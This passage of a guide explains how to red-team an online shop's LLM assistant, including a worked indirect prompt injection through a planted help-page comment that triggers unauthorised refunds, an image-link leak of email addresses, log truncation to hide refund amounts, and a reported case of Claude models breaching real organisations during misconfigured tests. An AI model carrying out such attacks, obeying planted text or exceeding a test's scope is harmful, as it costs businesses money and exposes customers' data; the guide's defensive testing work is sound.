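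The developers should stay available to explain how the system works, but they shouldn't decide which attacks are worth trying or which results count. NIST mentions a related conflict of interest, in which the same person conducts a formal assessment and is responsible for dealing with its findings.

### How much the testers should know

Security testers often describe tests as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much the testers know about the inside of the system. For the shop, the choices might look like this:

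| Knowledge | What the testers receive | What the test is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Outside only | The web address and ordinary customer accounts | Finding out what a stranger can discover and reach in the time available |
| Partial | The diagram, the list of tools and a general description of the filters as well | Imitating someone who has studied the assistant or worked with it |
| Full | The code, prompts, filter scores and logs as well | Finding as many faults as possible in the time available |

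The time limit makes an outside-only test less realistic than it seems. The testers have ten days, while a real attacker may be able to study the assistant for months. If the testers find nothing, the defences may be strong, or the testers may not have worked out how the assistant operates. Knowledge of a defence's design can also make attacks more successful, as it did against MELON.

A drawback of giving testers full knowledge is that they may find faults in the code that a stranger would be very unlikely to discover, so the report should state what an attacker would have to know. Such faults are still useful findings, because former employees know things that strangers don't and code sometimes leaks.

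How much the testers know can vary from one part of the assistant to another. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that a commercial model generally allows only black-box testing, because the customer can't examine its internal workings. The shop can still show the testers the code of its filter and permission check. NIST says that when a test covers both external and internal attackers, the external part usually comes first. The shop would probably get the most for its money from one day of outside-only testing, followed by testing with full knowledge. The first day would show what a stranger can learn, and the testers wouldn't spend the rest of the fortnight working out what the developers could have told them.

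### Defences on or off

OWASP wants production filters in place during a test, while GovRAMP requires providers to let testers past firewalls and other blocking devices when they attack a service from the internet. Both approaches make sense, because testing with every defence on shows what an attacker can reach, and testing with one switched off shows what would happen if somebody got past it.

Suppose the testers send 200 attacks with the shop's input filter on. The filter blocks 150, and the permission check stops every forbidden tool call that results from the other 50. The testers then switch off the filter and send the same 200 attacks. This time the permission check approves two forbidden refunds, because its code misreads order numbers in an old format. The first run missed this fault because the filter blocked both attacks, but an attacker who reworded either one enough to pass the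 filter could take money.

The testers got the two refunds with the filter off. To show that an attacker could take money from the assistant as it normally runs, they have to switch the filter back on and try to reword the messages to get past it. If they succeed, they have shown a complete attack from the chat box to the payment. If they run out of time, the finding is still a weakness behind the filter, and the developers should repair it. The testers should therefore record which defences were on for each result.

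The testers should begin with all defences on, then switch them off one at a time in the test copy. They should never switch off the permission check on the live assistant, where it protects real money.

The shop also needs to decide whether to leave account locks and alarms on during the test. If it locks an account after 20 suspicious messages, the testers may spend much of the test opening new accounts. The shop can exempt the testers' accounts and log when the lock would have applied. It may also suppress alarms to avoid flooding its staff, and the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests arranging this beforehand. But the alarms have to stay on if the shop wants to know whether its staff would notice an attack.

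### Permission from other companies

The shop can't authorise attacks on systems that belong to somebody else. Its assistant depends on a model provider, a cloud provider, a payment company and a delivery company. NIST notes that any other organisation that owns part of the network usually has to consent in writing. GovRAMP makes the service provider responsible for obtaining these permissions, and bars testing without explicit permission on record.

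The rules can differ even between services from the same company. The *Vulnerability Reporting* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, allows customers to run penetration tests on their own AWS infrastructure without prior approval if the services are on an approved list. Connect Customer, its contact-centre product, is not on that list, and AWS's *Load and penetration testing* page prohibits customers from running any security test on it. If the shop used Connect Customer to pass chats to its staff, the testers would have to stop where the assistant hands over the conversation. The shop should therefore check the rules for each individual service.

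The shop should also read the model provider's current terms and ask for a written answer wherever they are unclear. The provider may mistake a tester's jailbreak attempts for real abuse and suspend the account. The testers need their own account so that a suspension doesn't also stop the live assistant. The shop should ask whether the provider keeps the test messages and which logs it can supply. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns testers to respect query limits on commercial services and to avoid floods of requests and single requests designed to consume a lot of computing power. Providers can change their rules, so the shop should save a dated copy of each page it relied on.

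### Fitting the scope to the budget

Two testers working for ten days give the shop 20 tester-days. They might divide them like this:

| Work | Tester-days |
|---|---|
| Understanding the assistant and planning attacks | 2 |
| Attacking with all defences on | 9 |
| Attacking with one defence off | 4 |
| Repeating successful attacks and checking them on the live assistant | 2 |
| Writing the report | 3 |

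The charges for using the model are small by comparison. At 2p a message, 30,000 messages would cost £600. The shop's staff time may cost more. NIST says that working closely with testers can train IT staff but is likely to make the assessment longer.

The choice of testers also affects how much the test can cover. OWASP recommends combining expertise in AI with experience of attacking ordinary software. Someone who knows only jailbreaks might never examine the refund service, and a conventional tester might give up on a prompt injection after one failed attempt.

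A smaller test can still be useful. Ofcom's paper uses "red teaming" to mean probing a model for harmful content, and says it can range from one person examining a few harms to a large team covering many. If the shop can afford only ten tester-days, it should leave out something specific, such as the delivery-tracking tool, and say so in the report. OWASP advises agreeing the minimum coverage beforehand and treating gaps as findings. GovRAMP's assessors may treat a provider's failure to allow a required test as a high-risk finding.

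### The rules of engagement

The shop and the testers record these decisions in the rules of engagement. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that badly drafted rules lead to a low-value test at best. They also have a legal purpose, because they authorise attacks that an organisation's policies normally forbid. A draft for the shop might read:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Goals | Obtain a refund on another customer's order, or one above £100 without staff approval. Obtain another customer's record. Send data from the assistant to an outside server. |
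| In scope | The web and mobile chat, photo uploads, help-page comments, retrieval, the refund service, the delivery-tracking tool, and the assistant that summarises refunds for staff. |
| Out of scope | Payroll, the warehouse, real customers' accounts, and other companies' systems. |
| Minimum coverage | Try every route by which text can reach the model, and every tool. List anything not tested. |
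| Time | Ten working days, 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
| Accounts | Each tester has two customer accounts and one staff account, and shares them with nobody. The shop deletes them afterwards. |
| Test data | Use invented customers and orders. Log every comment, photo or document planted, so that the shop can remove it. |
| Refunds | Use the payment company's test mode. On the live assistant, request refunds only on the testers' own orders, up to £5 each and £50 in all. |
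| Spending | Model charges may not exceed £100 a day. |
| Prohibited | More than 60 messages a minute. Changes to real customers' data. Attempts to deceive staff, except through the refund summaries. |
| Stop conditions | A real customer's data appears, money moves beyond the limits, live replies take longer than ten seconds, or there are signs of a real attacker. |
| Contacts | Each side names one person and a deputy. Only the shop's contact can let testing resume. |
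| Serious findings | Telephone the shop's contact within an hour, without waiting for the report. |
| Evidence | Encrypt it, and delete it 60 days after the final report. |

The goals have to be specific. If the only goal were to make the assistant misbehave, the testers might spend three days getting it to write rude replies, which would embarrass the shop but cost it very little. Prohibitions need the same precision, and NIST recommends wording them so that they leave no room for interpretation. A limit of 60 messages a minute is clearer than a ban on overloading the chat, which could lead to an argument about what counts as overloading.

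Each tester needs two customer accounts, so that they can use one to attack the other. For the same reason, GovRAMP requires two complete customer environments when testers try to get from one customer's part of a cloud service into another's. Giving each tester separate accounts also lets the shop see in its logs who did what.

The parties should decide in advance how far to take a successful attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes between indicating that an attack might work, providing evidence that it would, and confirming that it does. The testers should confirm that an attack on refunds works, since the test mode makes this harmless. For an attack on customer records, they need to copy only one invented record, not the whole database.

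When a stop condition occurs, NIST recommends pausing until the organisation has dealt with the incident and approved a restart. Often only work on the affected system has to stop. For example, if a real customer's address appears in a reply, the testers could stop testing retrieval, keep only the evidence they need, and continue with the permission check in the test copy once the shop's contact agrees.

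NIST also recommends involving lawyers in intrusive tests. With an outside firm, the contract should cover confidentiality and who pays for accidental damage. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds a ban on subcontracting, which would stop the firm from passing the shop's prompts and known bypasses to people the shop has not vetted.

### Enforcing the limits

A written limit relies on the tester being careful, and people mistype addresses and leave programs running overnight. An AI agent running the tests can make the same kind of mistake much faster, and may also pursue its goal through systems nobody meant to include. In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, which shows why limits on such agents need technical enforcement.

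In the shop's test, the agent's network connection should reach only the test copy and the model provider. The agent should hold credentials for test accounts and the payment company's test mode, but none for the live systems. A separate program should block further model requests once charges reach £100 in a day, and a member of staff should be able to cut the agent's connection without relying on the agent. People, rather than the agent, should carry out the final checks on the live assistant.

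Before the first attack, the testers should try to connect to an excluded address and to send a request after reaching the spending limit. If either attempt succeeds, the test isn't ready to start.

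## Carrying out the penetration test

Once the limits work, the shop's two testers can begin. NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. This division dates from 2008 and still fits LLM applications, although an LLM changes much of what testers do during discovery and attack.

### NIST's phases when the system contains a model

The planning phase involves no testing. It produces the goals and rules that the shop and its testers have already agreed.

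During discovery, the testers first gather information, for example by scanning for servers that respond and recording which version of each program they run. They then compare the results with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own knowledge. This still works for the shop's web server, refund service and installed libraries. It works much less well for the model's behaviour, because no database can list how a particular system prompt will interact with a particular returns page. So the testers have to list the routes by which an outsider's text can reach the model and the actions the model can request, then work out which combinations could do harm.

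In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit each suspected weakness. A successful attack confirms that the weakness exists, and if they can't exploit it, NIST tells them to try another. With an LLM, it is hard to tell when an attack is impossible, because one that fails four times may work on the fifth. The testers should therefore decide beforehand how many times to try each line of attack. They also need to repeat successful attacks, because OWASP wants each finding to include the steps for reproducing it and how often those steps worked.

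NIST draws a loop from attack back to discovery because many attacks gain the testers only part of what they want, and they use that part to look for the next weakness. NIST describes conventional attacks that only teach the testers more about the target, so OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* seems to overstate the difference when it treats partial success as peculiar to AI systems, on the grounds that a conventional system either grants access or doesn't. The same OWASP page states that an AI red teamer does not run a port scan, a search for network services that accept connections. Somebody hired only to test a model may not need one, but one of the shop's testers does, because an attacker who can connect directly to the refund service doesn't need to fool the assistant.

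Reporting runs alongside the other phases. The testers keep logs throughout and send the shop periodic reports before the final one.

NIST also advises testers to imitate both the most likely and the most damaging attacks, including abuse by an administrator. For the shop, the most likely attack might come from a customer who lies in the chat, and the most damaging from an employee who can edit every help page. Testers who plan for both are less likely to spend all ten days testing only the chat.

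### Newer methods for AI systems

OWASP published a GenAI Red Teaming Manual in 2026. According to OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, it has eight phases and covers safety and robustness as well as security. NeuralTrust (2026), an AI security company that contributed to the manual, describes each phase. They correspond roughly to NIST's four:

| NIST phase | Phase in OWASP's manual | Work at the shop |
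|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planning and scoping | Agree the rules of engagement |
| Discovery | Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Infer which model the assistant uses, for example from how it refuses |
| Discovery | Surface mapping | Chart the routes in, the tools and the defences |
| Attack | Exploitation | Try injections, jailbreaks and false help-page comments |
| Attack | Persistence and escalation | See whether an attack outlasts one chat or triggers an action that customers may not take |
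| Attack | Post-exploitation and impact | Measure how much money or data an attacker could take |
| Reporting | Evaluation and reporting | Score the results and write them up |
| Reporting | Post-engagement and remediation | Turn each confirmed attack into a detection rule and a regression test |

An attack on an LLM application may need only text to persist, whereas in a conventional test, someone who has broken into a server may install more tools on it. At the shop, a malicious comment under a help page keeps working until someone deletes it, and if the assistant remembers past conversations, a false statement from one chat may affect another a week later. After each successful attack, the testers should therefore open a new chat and check whether the effect is still there.

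The manual's final phase goes further than NIST's reporting phase, which ends with advice on repairs. In July 2026 the manual was still open for public comment, so a team that cites it should record which version it followed.

A separate document, the AI Testing Guide (OWASP, 2025), supplies 32 test cases, of which 14 concern the application, seven the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. Its stated purpose is to test whether AI systems are trustworthy, which is broader than security. The shop's testers would choose indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leaks and resource exhaustion. They could leave content bias and explainability to another team, and skip fine-tuning poisoning if the shop does no fine-tuning. Testers who work through the cases one by one may still miss an attack that involves several of them. The refund attack at the end of this section involves three: indirect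 injection, limits on an agent's behaviour, and the boundary around a plug-in.

The Japan AI Safety Institute proposes that testers begin with individual prompts that are not specific to the system, to learn which techniques the model is weak against. They then adapt the successful techniques to the application, and finally attack the entire system. The institute considers this order efficient because many attacks share a first step, such as getting the model to disregard its system prompt, which testers need to work out only once.

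The institute recommends adapting a technique by working backwards from the harm. At the shop, the testers might start with a refund on somebody else's order and identify the tool call that would cause it. They then consider what text could lead the model to write that call, and where an outsider could put that text. The testers change the plan as they see how the assistant responds.

When time is short, starting with individual prompts can leave too little of it for other tests. The shop's developers have already tried hundreds of prompts, and their regression results are in the handover. Half a day should be enough to confirm which techniques still work, and the testers will need the rest of the time for the refund service and the retrieval code.

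### The four layers of an agent

An attack can succeed in one of OWASP's four layers and fail in the next, so the testers record the result for each.

At the reasoning layer, where ordinary web testing is of little use, the testers try to change what the model sets out to do. They use every route by which outside text reaches the model, and they test single messages separately from long conversations, because OWASP warns that a model may follow a rule on the first turn and break it by the tenth. They also create faults on purpose, for example by making the order look-up return an error to see whether the assistant then accepts the customer's claim about what a kettle cost. An attack succeeds at this layer if the model acts on the attacker's instructions, such as by writing a forbidden tool call, even if something later blocks the call.

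Conventional penetration testing is very useful at the tool layer, which consists of conventional code. The testers send altered tool calls straight to the refund service, changing one value at a time, and try to use tools that a customer shouldn't be able to reach. A test attack succeeds if the software carries out an action the customer wasn't entitled to. The usual web attacks also apply. If the delivery-tracking tool accepts a web address, a tester can give it the address of one of the shop's internal servers. If the tool fetches the page, it has a fault called server-side request forgery, which an attacker could use to read pages that are closed to the internet. OWASP recommends checking for this fault, and for SQL injection, in the servers that connect models to tools.

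The infrastructure layer includes the gateway in front of the shop's services, the passwords and keys they use, and the logs. NIST notes that attackers can usually exploit insecure default settings easily, so the testers look for those first. A successful test might find a working key in a public file, or a route to the refund service that avoids the gateway. OWASP adds a check for whether an attacker can use the agent to suppress or alter its own logs, which conventional testers might not think to test. For example, if the logging program cuts off tool calls after 2,000 characters, a tester might keep the refund amount out of the log by getting the assistant to write a very long reason for the refund.

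The shop's test must include the fourth layer, communication between agents, because the shop has two assistants. The one that talks to customers passes refunds above £100 to the one that writes summaries for staff. The testers try to alter messages between them, forge the sender's identity, or hide a customer's words where the first assistant's conclusions should go. They succeed if the second assistant treats a customer's claim as something the shop has verified. Conventional testing can establish whether the receiving program checks who sent a message, but not whether the sender had already been manipulated.

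A person makes the final decision on these refunds, and OWASP recommends testing that person's review too, since false urgency, confusing information or repetition may weaken it. The shop could give an employee a queue of 40 invented refunds in the test copy, three of them with false summaries. The employee should know that a test is taking place, but not which summaries are false. Even if the employee caught all three, a short, announced exercise would be weak evidence of how well they would review refunds on a busy Monday in January.

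### The five layers of retrieval

Retrieval has its own path through the application, so OWASP gives it a separate set of layers. The examples are for the shop:

| Layer | What the testers try | What counts as success | Where ordinary testing applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | Upload a damaged or booby-trapped photo | The program that reads it crashes or runs the attacker's code | Almost entirely |
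| Indexing | Write a long comment, so that the index splits it and stores the second half without the customer's name | The assistant receives the half with no sign of who wrote it | Tests of who may write to the index |
| Search | Write a comment that ranks above the official returns policy | The assistant receives the comment instead of the policy | Tests of who may read which record |
| Prompt assembly | Post under the name "Returns Department" | The model gives the comment the authority of a shop policy | Tests of whether the form lets a customer forge the author's name |
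| Output | Get a link or image into the reply | The customer's browser contacts the attacker's server | Standard tests for injected web content |

OWASP observes that many retrieval failures come from configuration, such as access rules that are never applied to the index, and that testers who only write prompts won't find them.

A comment can also do harm without containing any instruction. If a tester writes that the shop accepts returns for 90 days, when the real limit is 30, the assistant may repeat the false figure. A filter that looks for commands would miss this comment. To see whether the comment changes the assistant's answers, the testers ask the same questions before and after posting it.

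The testers should also try comments that are only loosely related to the question. OWASP warns against testing only a document that is certain to rank first in the search, because reordering the results can bring up unexpected passages. For example, a comment on the gift-wrapping page might turn up in an answer about returns.

### Agreeing the minimum coverage

Testers tend to pursue whichever attacks look promising. If the comment attack looks promising on the second day, they may still be improving it on the eighth, and nobody will have tested photo uploads. Setting minimum coverage in advance prevents this. OWASP wants that minimum to specify the layers, the depth of testing in each, and the number of attacks or documents involved.

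The shop has five routes by which outside text reaches the model, and the rules of engagement name three goals, which makes 15 combinations. Suppose the agreed minimum is 20 attempts at each. By the end of the test, the record might look like this:

| Route | Unauthorised refund | Another customer's record | Data sent outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | 240 attempts | 90 | 60 |
| Help-page comment | 100 | 40 | 50 |
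| Photo upload | 30 | 30 | Not tested |
| Delivery note | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Tracking result | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Each gap in the testing needs a reason. The program that reads photos broke on the eighth day, before the testers had finished testing it. The delivery company's test service returns only fixed replies, so the testers could not put text into a tracking result without building an imitation of the service, which would have taken two tester-days.

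If the report omits the tracking tool's results without marking them "not tested", the shop's manager would probably take the omission as good news. Listing the gap as a finding also lets the manager decide, for example, whether to pay for the two extra days or switch off the tool until someone has tested it.

The counts measure the number of attempts but not their quality, so a hundred copies of one weak attack would meet the minimum. The testers should therefore list the techniques they used in each combination. The shop should also set the minimum low enough to leave time for following leads. If meeting the minimum takes about half of the 13 tester-days set aside for attacks, the testers can spend the other half where they think best.

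### What to give to tools and what to people

The Japan AI Safety Institute describes three ways to carry out attacks. Automated tools send stored attacks one after another. They cover known techniques quickly and can repeat a run exactly, but they work less well on anything specific to the application. Experts can adapt their attacks to the system's responses, but the results depend on their skill. AI agents write new attacks to reach a goal the tester sets. They sometimes find ways to attack that experts hadn't considered, but they need considerable tuning.

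In 2008 NIST described much the same division for ordinary software. It said automated scanners were far faster, but people could find new or obscure vulnerabilities that the scanners missed. Both accounts are expert advice, not measurements. Nasr and colleagues measured the difference in 2025. Their contest entrants broke every scenario compared, including those that the automated search failed to break. But none of the scenarios involved a particular shop's refund code. Two hired testers may do worse than a crowd, or better if they can read the code.

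Automated scans also report many failed attacks as successful, the institute warns, so an expert has to check the reported successes by hand. Suppose a tool sends the shop's assistant 600 stored attacks and marks 40 as successful because the replies discuss giving a refund. A tester reads those 40 replies and finds that 26 only explain the returns policy.

The tester searches the tool-call log and finds three forbidden refund requests that the scan had missed. In each case, the assistant had sent the request before refusing in its reply. OWASP advises checking for such effects where they occur, because that usually works better than scanning the model's replies. The shop's testers should connect the scanning tool to the refund log before relying on its counts.

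The shop could sensibly use the automated tool to run stored attacks and repeat anything that works. Within the limits set earlier, an AI agent can produce variations on an attack that a person has planned. People would choose the goals, read the code, connect weaknesses in different layers and confirm each result. The access-control tests don't need an AI agent, since a short script can send the same altered requests every time.

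### From a planted comment to a refund

In this example, which again uses invented counts, the testers try to get a refund by planting hostile text in a help page. They work in the test copy, with every defence and the payment company's test mode turned on.

The first tester plays the attacker. She orders an £80 coffee machine, then uses an ordinary customer account to post a comment under the returns page. The comment is meant to make the assistant refund her order when someone else asks about returns. A fraudster might try this if their own refund requests had begun to attract attention, because the requests would now come from strangers' chats.

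The second tester plays an honest customer. He opens 50 new chats and asks ordinary questions about returns. The model requests the attacker's refund in 12 of the chats, and the permission check blocks all 12 requests because the order isn't the second tester's.

So far the testers have found an injection that cost the shop nothing. They return to discovery and read the 12 refused tool calls, each of which contains an order number, a sum and a customer number. The model had filled in the second tester's customer number because he was logged in. In the code, they find that the permission check compares the order with the customer number in the tool call, which the model wrote. It should use the number from the login session.

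To confirm this, the second tester stays logged in as himself and sends a tool call directly to the permission check, with the attacker's order and customer number. The check approves it. The developers had tested requests for another customer's order, but always with the logged-in person's own customer number, so the code had passed.

The first tester now adds her customer number to her comment, and her colleague repeats the 50 chats. They reset the order after each chat, because otherwise the check for earlier refunds would block every attempt after the first success.

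| Point in the application | First comment, 50 chats | Second comment, 50 chats |
|---|---|---|
| Comment form | Published it without review | Published it without review |
| Input filter | Passed all 50 questions and never received the comment | The same |
| Retrieval | Returned the comment in 41 | Returned the comment in 43 |
| Model | Requested the refund in 12 | Requested the refund in 8 |
| Permission check | Refused all 12 | Approved all 8 |
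| Payment service | Received no requests | Paid £80 in test mode 8 times |
| Output filter | Passed all 50 replies, 5 of which wrongly promised a refund | Passed all 50 replies, none of which mentioned a refund |
| Alarms | None | None |
| Outcome for the shop | No money lost, five customers misled | Eight unauthorised refunds |

The second comment worked on the model less often than the first, although with so few chats the difference may be due to chance. The second attack was still much more serious because only it moved money, but a team that tested only the model would have ranked the first as more serious.

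The results at each point also help the developers choose a repair. Reviewing comments before publication would block this route, but an attacker might reach the same fault through a delivery note or a photo. If the permission check takes the customer number from the login session, an attacker can't exploit this fault through any of those routes. The missing alarms are a separate weakness, because twelve refused requests for the same stranger's order, from a customer who had only asked about returns, should have alerted somebody.

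The testers telephone the shop's contact within the hour, as the rules require. To find out whether the live site has the same fault, they first compare its version of the permission check with the one in the copy. Then, with the contact's agreement, they send the live site a single altered request for a £5 refund between their own two accounts. If the shop pays, the live site has the fault, and the developers can repair it at once. The testers don't post the comment on the live site, because a real customer might ask about returns while it is up.

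The testers keep both comments, all 100 questions, the retrieved passages, the tool calls and the payment records as evidence. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends sending manual attacks through a proxy (a program that records everything passing through it) and taking screenshots of each successful attack. The developers will need these records to repeat the attack after the repair.

When the attacks end, the testers delete their comments and confirm that searches no longer return them. The shop closes the test accounts and turns any disabled defences back on.

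## Measuring, grading and reporting findings, and testing the repairs

The attacks have ended, and the shop's testers have to turn their logs into findings that the developers can act on. The planted comment that triggered refunds will be the main one. The testers also succeeded with another comment under the returns page, which they wrote to make the assistant put an image in its reply, with the customer's email address hidden in the image's web link. When the chat page loaded the image, the testers' own server received the email address. This worked in three of the 50 chats in which the second tester asked about returns. (All the shop's counts in this section are invented.)

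Suppose a comment made the assistant leak email addresses in three of 50 attempts. If the testers report only that the leak is possible, a developer who repeats the attack five times has about a 73 per cent chance of seeing no leak, and might close the finding as a mistake. If they also report the success rate, the developer knows to keep trying.

### The rate and its conditions

Three in 50 is 6 per cent. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that such a rate depends on the model, but also on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how testers choose their samples. The finding therefore has to state which comment the testers used, what the customer asked, which versions and settings were running, which defences were on, and what counted as a success.

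It also has to state which chats the testers counted. If retrieval returned the comment in only 40 of the 50 chats, the attack worked in 6 per cent of all chats and in 7.5 per cent of those where the model received the comment. The shop needs the first rate to estimate its losses, and a developer working on the model's instructions needs the second.

Testers can inflate a success rate without meaning to. Suppose they try ten wordings of an attack in five chats each and report only the best result. If every wording has a true success rate of 6 per cent, there is still a 28 per cent chance that at least one will succeed in two or more of its five chats, giving it an apparent rate of 40 per cent or higher. Testers should choose the wording first and then measure it in new chats.

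Conditions matter most when somebody compares two rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a comparison makes sense only if both rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them well. Their example is a medical trial that compares survival after three years on one treatment with survival after two years on another. A security tester makes a similar mistake by comparing the success rate of single attempts with a rate that counts an attack as successful if any of 20 attempts works.

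### Three successes in 50

With only 50 chats, the true rate could be well above or below 6 per cent. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval, which statistical software can calculate, runs from about 1.3 to 16.5 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were at the upper end.

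The refund attack worked in eight of 50 chats, or 16 per cent, with an interval of 7.2 to 29.1 per cent. It looks more reliable than the image attack, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who gets many tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If an attack succeeds on 6 per cent of tries, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71 per cent. In the image attack, each customer who asks about returns is another try, so the attacker only has to leave the comment up until 20 have asked. The chance could be anywhere from under 25 per cent to about 97 per cent, because the 6 per cent rate is uncertain.

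The formula assumes that *p* stays the same across tries. Suppose all three leaks came from questions about returning gifts, and the comment always works with those questions and never with others. The formula still holds for 20 customers who ask a random mix of questions, but not for a tester who repeats one question 20 times, because that question will cause a leak either every time or never. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (the setting that controls how much a model's output varies). The average success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the rates for individual prompts became much more varied. Testers should therefore record results for each question as well as the total.

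### What no success means

Suppose the developers add a line to the system prompt that forbids images, and the attack then fails in all 50 new chats. Its success rate may still not be zero, because any rate up to about 5.8 per cent is reasonably consistent with this result. The testers get this one-sided 95 per cent upper bound by solving (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, where *p* is the success rate. The bound is barely below the 6 per cent they measured before the repair.

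The bound falls slowly as the number of clean attempts grows:

| Attempts with no success | 95 per cent upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of attempts. Kaur also gives 299 as the number needed at a rate of 1 per cent, and considers how strongly a clean run favours one rate over another twice as high. It takes 458 clean attempts to shift the odds tenfold in favour of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent. For rates of 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, 520 clean attempts shift the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. A team that claims to have halved the rate of a rare failure therefore needs far more evidence than a few hundred clean prompts.

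The same arithmetic lies behind the earlier correction to IMDA's figure of 10,000 prompts for detecting a 0.01 per cent failure rate. If *c* is the required chance of seeing at least one failure, the number of prompts is:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *c* at 0.9999 and *p* at 0.0001, *n* is about 92,100. IMDA may have based its figure on the average of one failure per 10,000 prompts, but 10,000 prompts would still have a 37 per cent chance of producing none. The correction strengthens the footnote's point that brute-force testing may be impractical for failures this rare.

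### Why an adaptive attacker needs a different count

These formulas do not cover an attacker who adapts, because they assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so the chance of success may rise during the attack. The colleague who reworded messages blocked by version C got 38 of 45 past the filter, a result nobody could have calculated from the filter's score on the original wordings.

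One solution is to count whole campaigns instead of messages. The shop could ask ten people to attack separately, each with 200 messages, and count how many reach the goal. If the ten people don't share what they learn, their campaigns are roughly independent and the formulas apply again. But even if all ten fail, the upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is about 26 per cent, and it applies only to attackers of similar skill who send the same number of messages.

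A failed campaign can still be good evidence that a system is safe if the attacker would probably have beaten a weak defence. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both, its failure is no evidence. These rates are made up, and a real team would have to estimate its own, for instance by trying the same attackers on a deliberately weakened copy of the system. Kaur thinks the most important open question about the method is how adaptive attacks behave against rare failures.

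### When the judge is wrong

All the calculations so far assume that the testers counted the successes correctly. In the automated scan described earlier, the tool reported 40 successful refund attacks out of 600. A tester rejected 26 of them and found three that the tool had missed. The reported rate was 6.7 per cent, but the correct rate was 17 in 600, or 2.8 per cent.

The tool wrongly marked 26 of the 583 failed attacks (4.5 per cent) as successes. At that rate, it would report about 27 successes in 600 attacks even if every attack failed. A developer trying to reduce that count to zero could spend weeks changing an assistant that needed no repair.

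Missed successes, by contrast, make the measured success rate too low. The tool missed three of 17, or about 18 per cent. If a judge with that miss rate finds no successes in 299 attempts, the upper bound on the real success rate is about 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Repeated attempts make a false report of success more likely. If a judge wrongly reports success in 2 per cent of failed attempts and its errors are independent, it has a 33 per cent chance of reporting at least one success in 20 failed attempts. The risk is greatest when the same judge both picks the most promising of 20 replies and decides whether that reply succeeded.

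The best judge depends on what the tester is looking for. IMDA notes that fixed text patterns cost little to run and always give the same verdict, but miss harmful content that a model has paraphrased or spelt unusually. An LLM judge handles paraphrase better, but its verdicts may vary between runs and it may favour longer replies. An LLM retrained for one kind of judgment is more consistent, but may not work well for other kinds. IMDA recommends that experts check a sample by hand.

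That sample has to include replies that the judge counted as failed attacks, or nobody will find the successes it missed. This can take a lot of reading. A tester who read 100 of the 560 unreported replies in the refund scan would have had only about a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three missed successes. For attacks that cause an action, the testers can search the logs instead. Abusive or misleading replies are harder to assess without human judgment, so the testers should write down what counts as abusive or misleading before they start and have two people judge the borderline cases separately.

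### Severity

A success rate does not show how much a weakness matters. IMDA warns that an application can pass with 99 per cent accuracy while the remaining 1 per cent of failures are critical. The testers therefore also consider the harm, the access an attacker needs, how reliably the attack works and whether the shop can undo the damage:

| Finding | Consequence | Access needed | Reliability | Can the shop undo it? | Severity |
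|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment triggers a refund | The attacker keeps the goods and gets up to £100 back | A customer account and a paid order | 8 of 50 chats | Partly, if it can recover the money | High |
| Comment sends out an email address | A stranger receives customers' data | A customer account | 3 of 50 chats | No | High |
| Comment makes the assistant promise a refund | A customer expects money that won't come | A customer account | 5 of 50 chats | Yes, with an apology | Low |

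The email leak succeeds less often than the false promise in these tests, but the testers rate it much higher because the shop can't get leaked data back. OWASP likewise says that testers should not dismiss a high-impact outcome just because they seldom saw it.

For agents, OWASP's factors include how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. For retrieval, OWASP adds whether the attack crosses an access boundary and whether it affects one document or a source that many people use. A comment on the returns page is serious by several of these measures because it stays up between chats and may reach every customer who asks about returns.

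### CVSS and OWASP's scoring system for agents

Security teams often also want a number, so that they can sort AI findings alongside ordinary software faults. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how an attacker reaches the fault, what privileges they need, and how much harm they can do to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 scores harm to the faulty system separately from harm to other systems, which is useful when scoring faults in an agent that passes requests to a payment service.

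OWASP is developing an addition for agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP's argument for it is that the same fault can do more harm in software that plans, uses tools and remembers. The calculation starts from the CVSS score and adds part of the distance to 10:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*

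*F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the fault, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the fault is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

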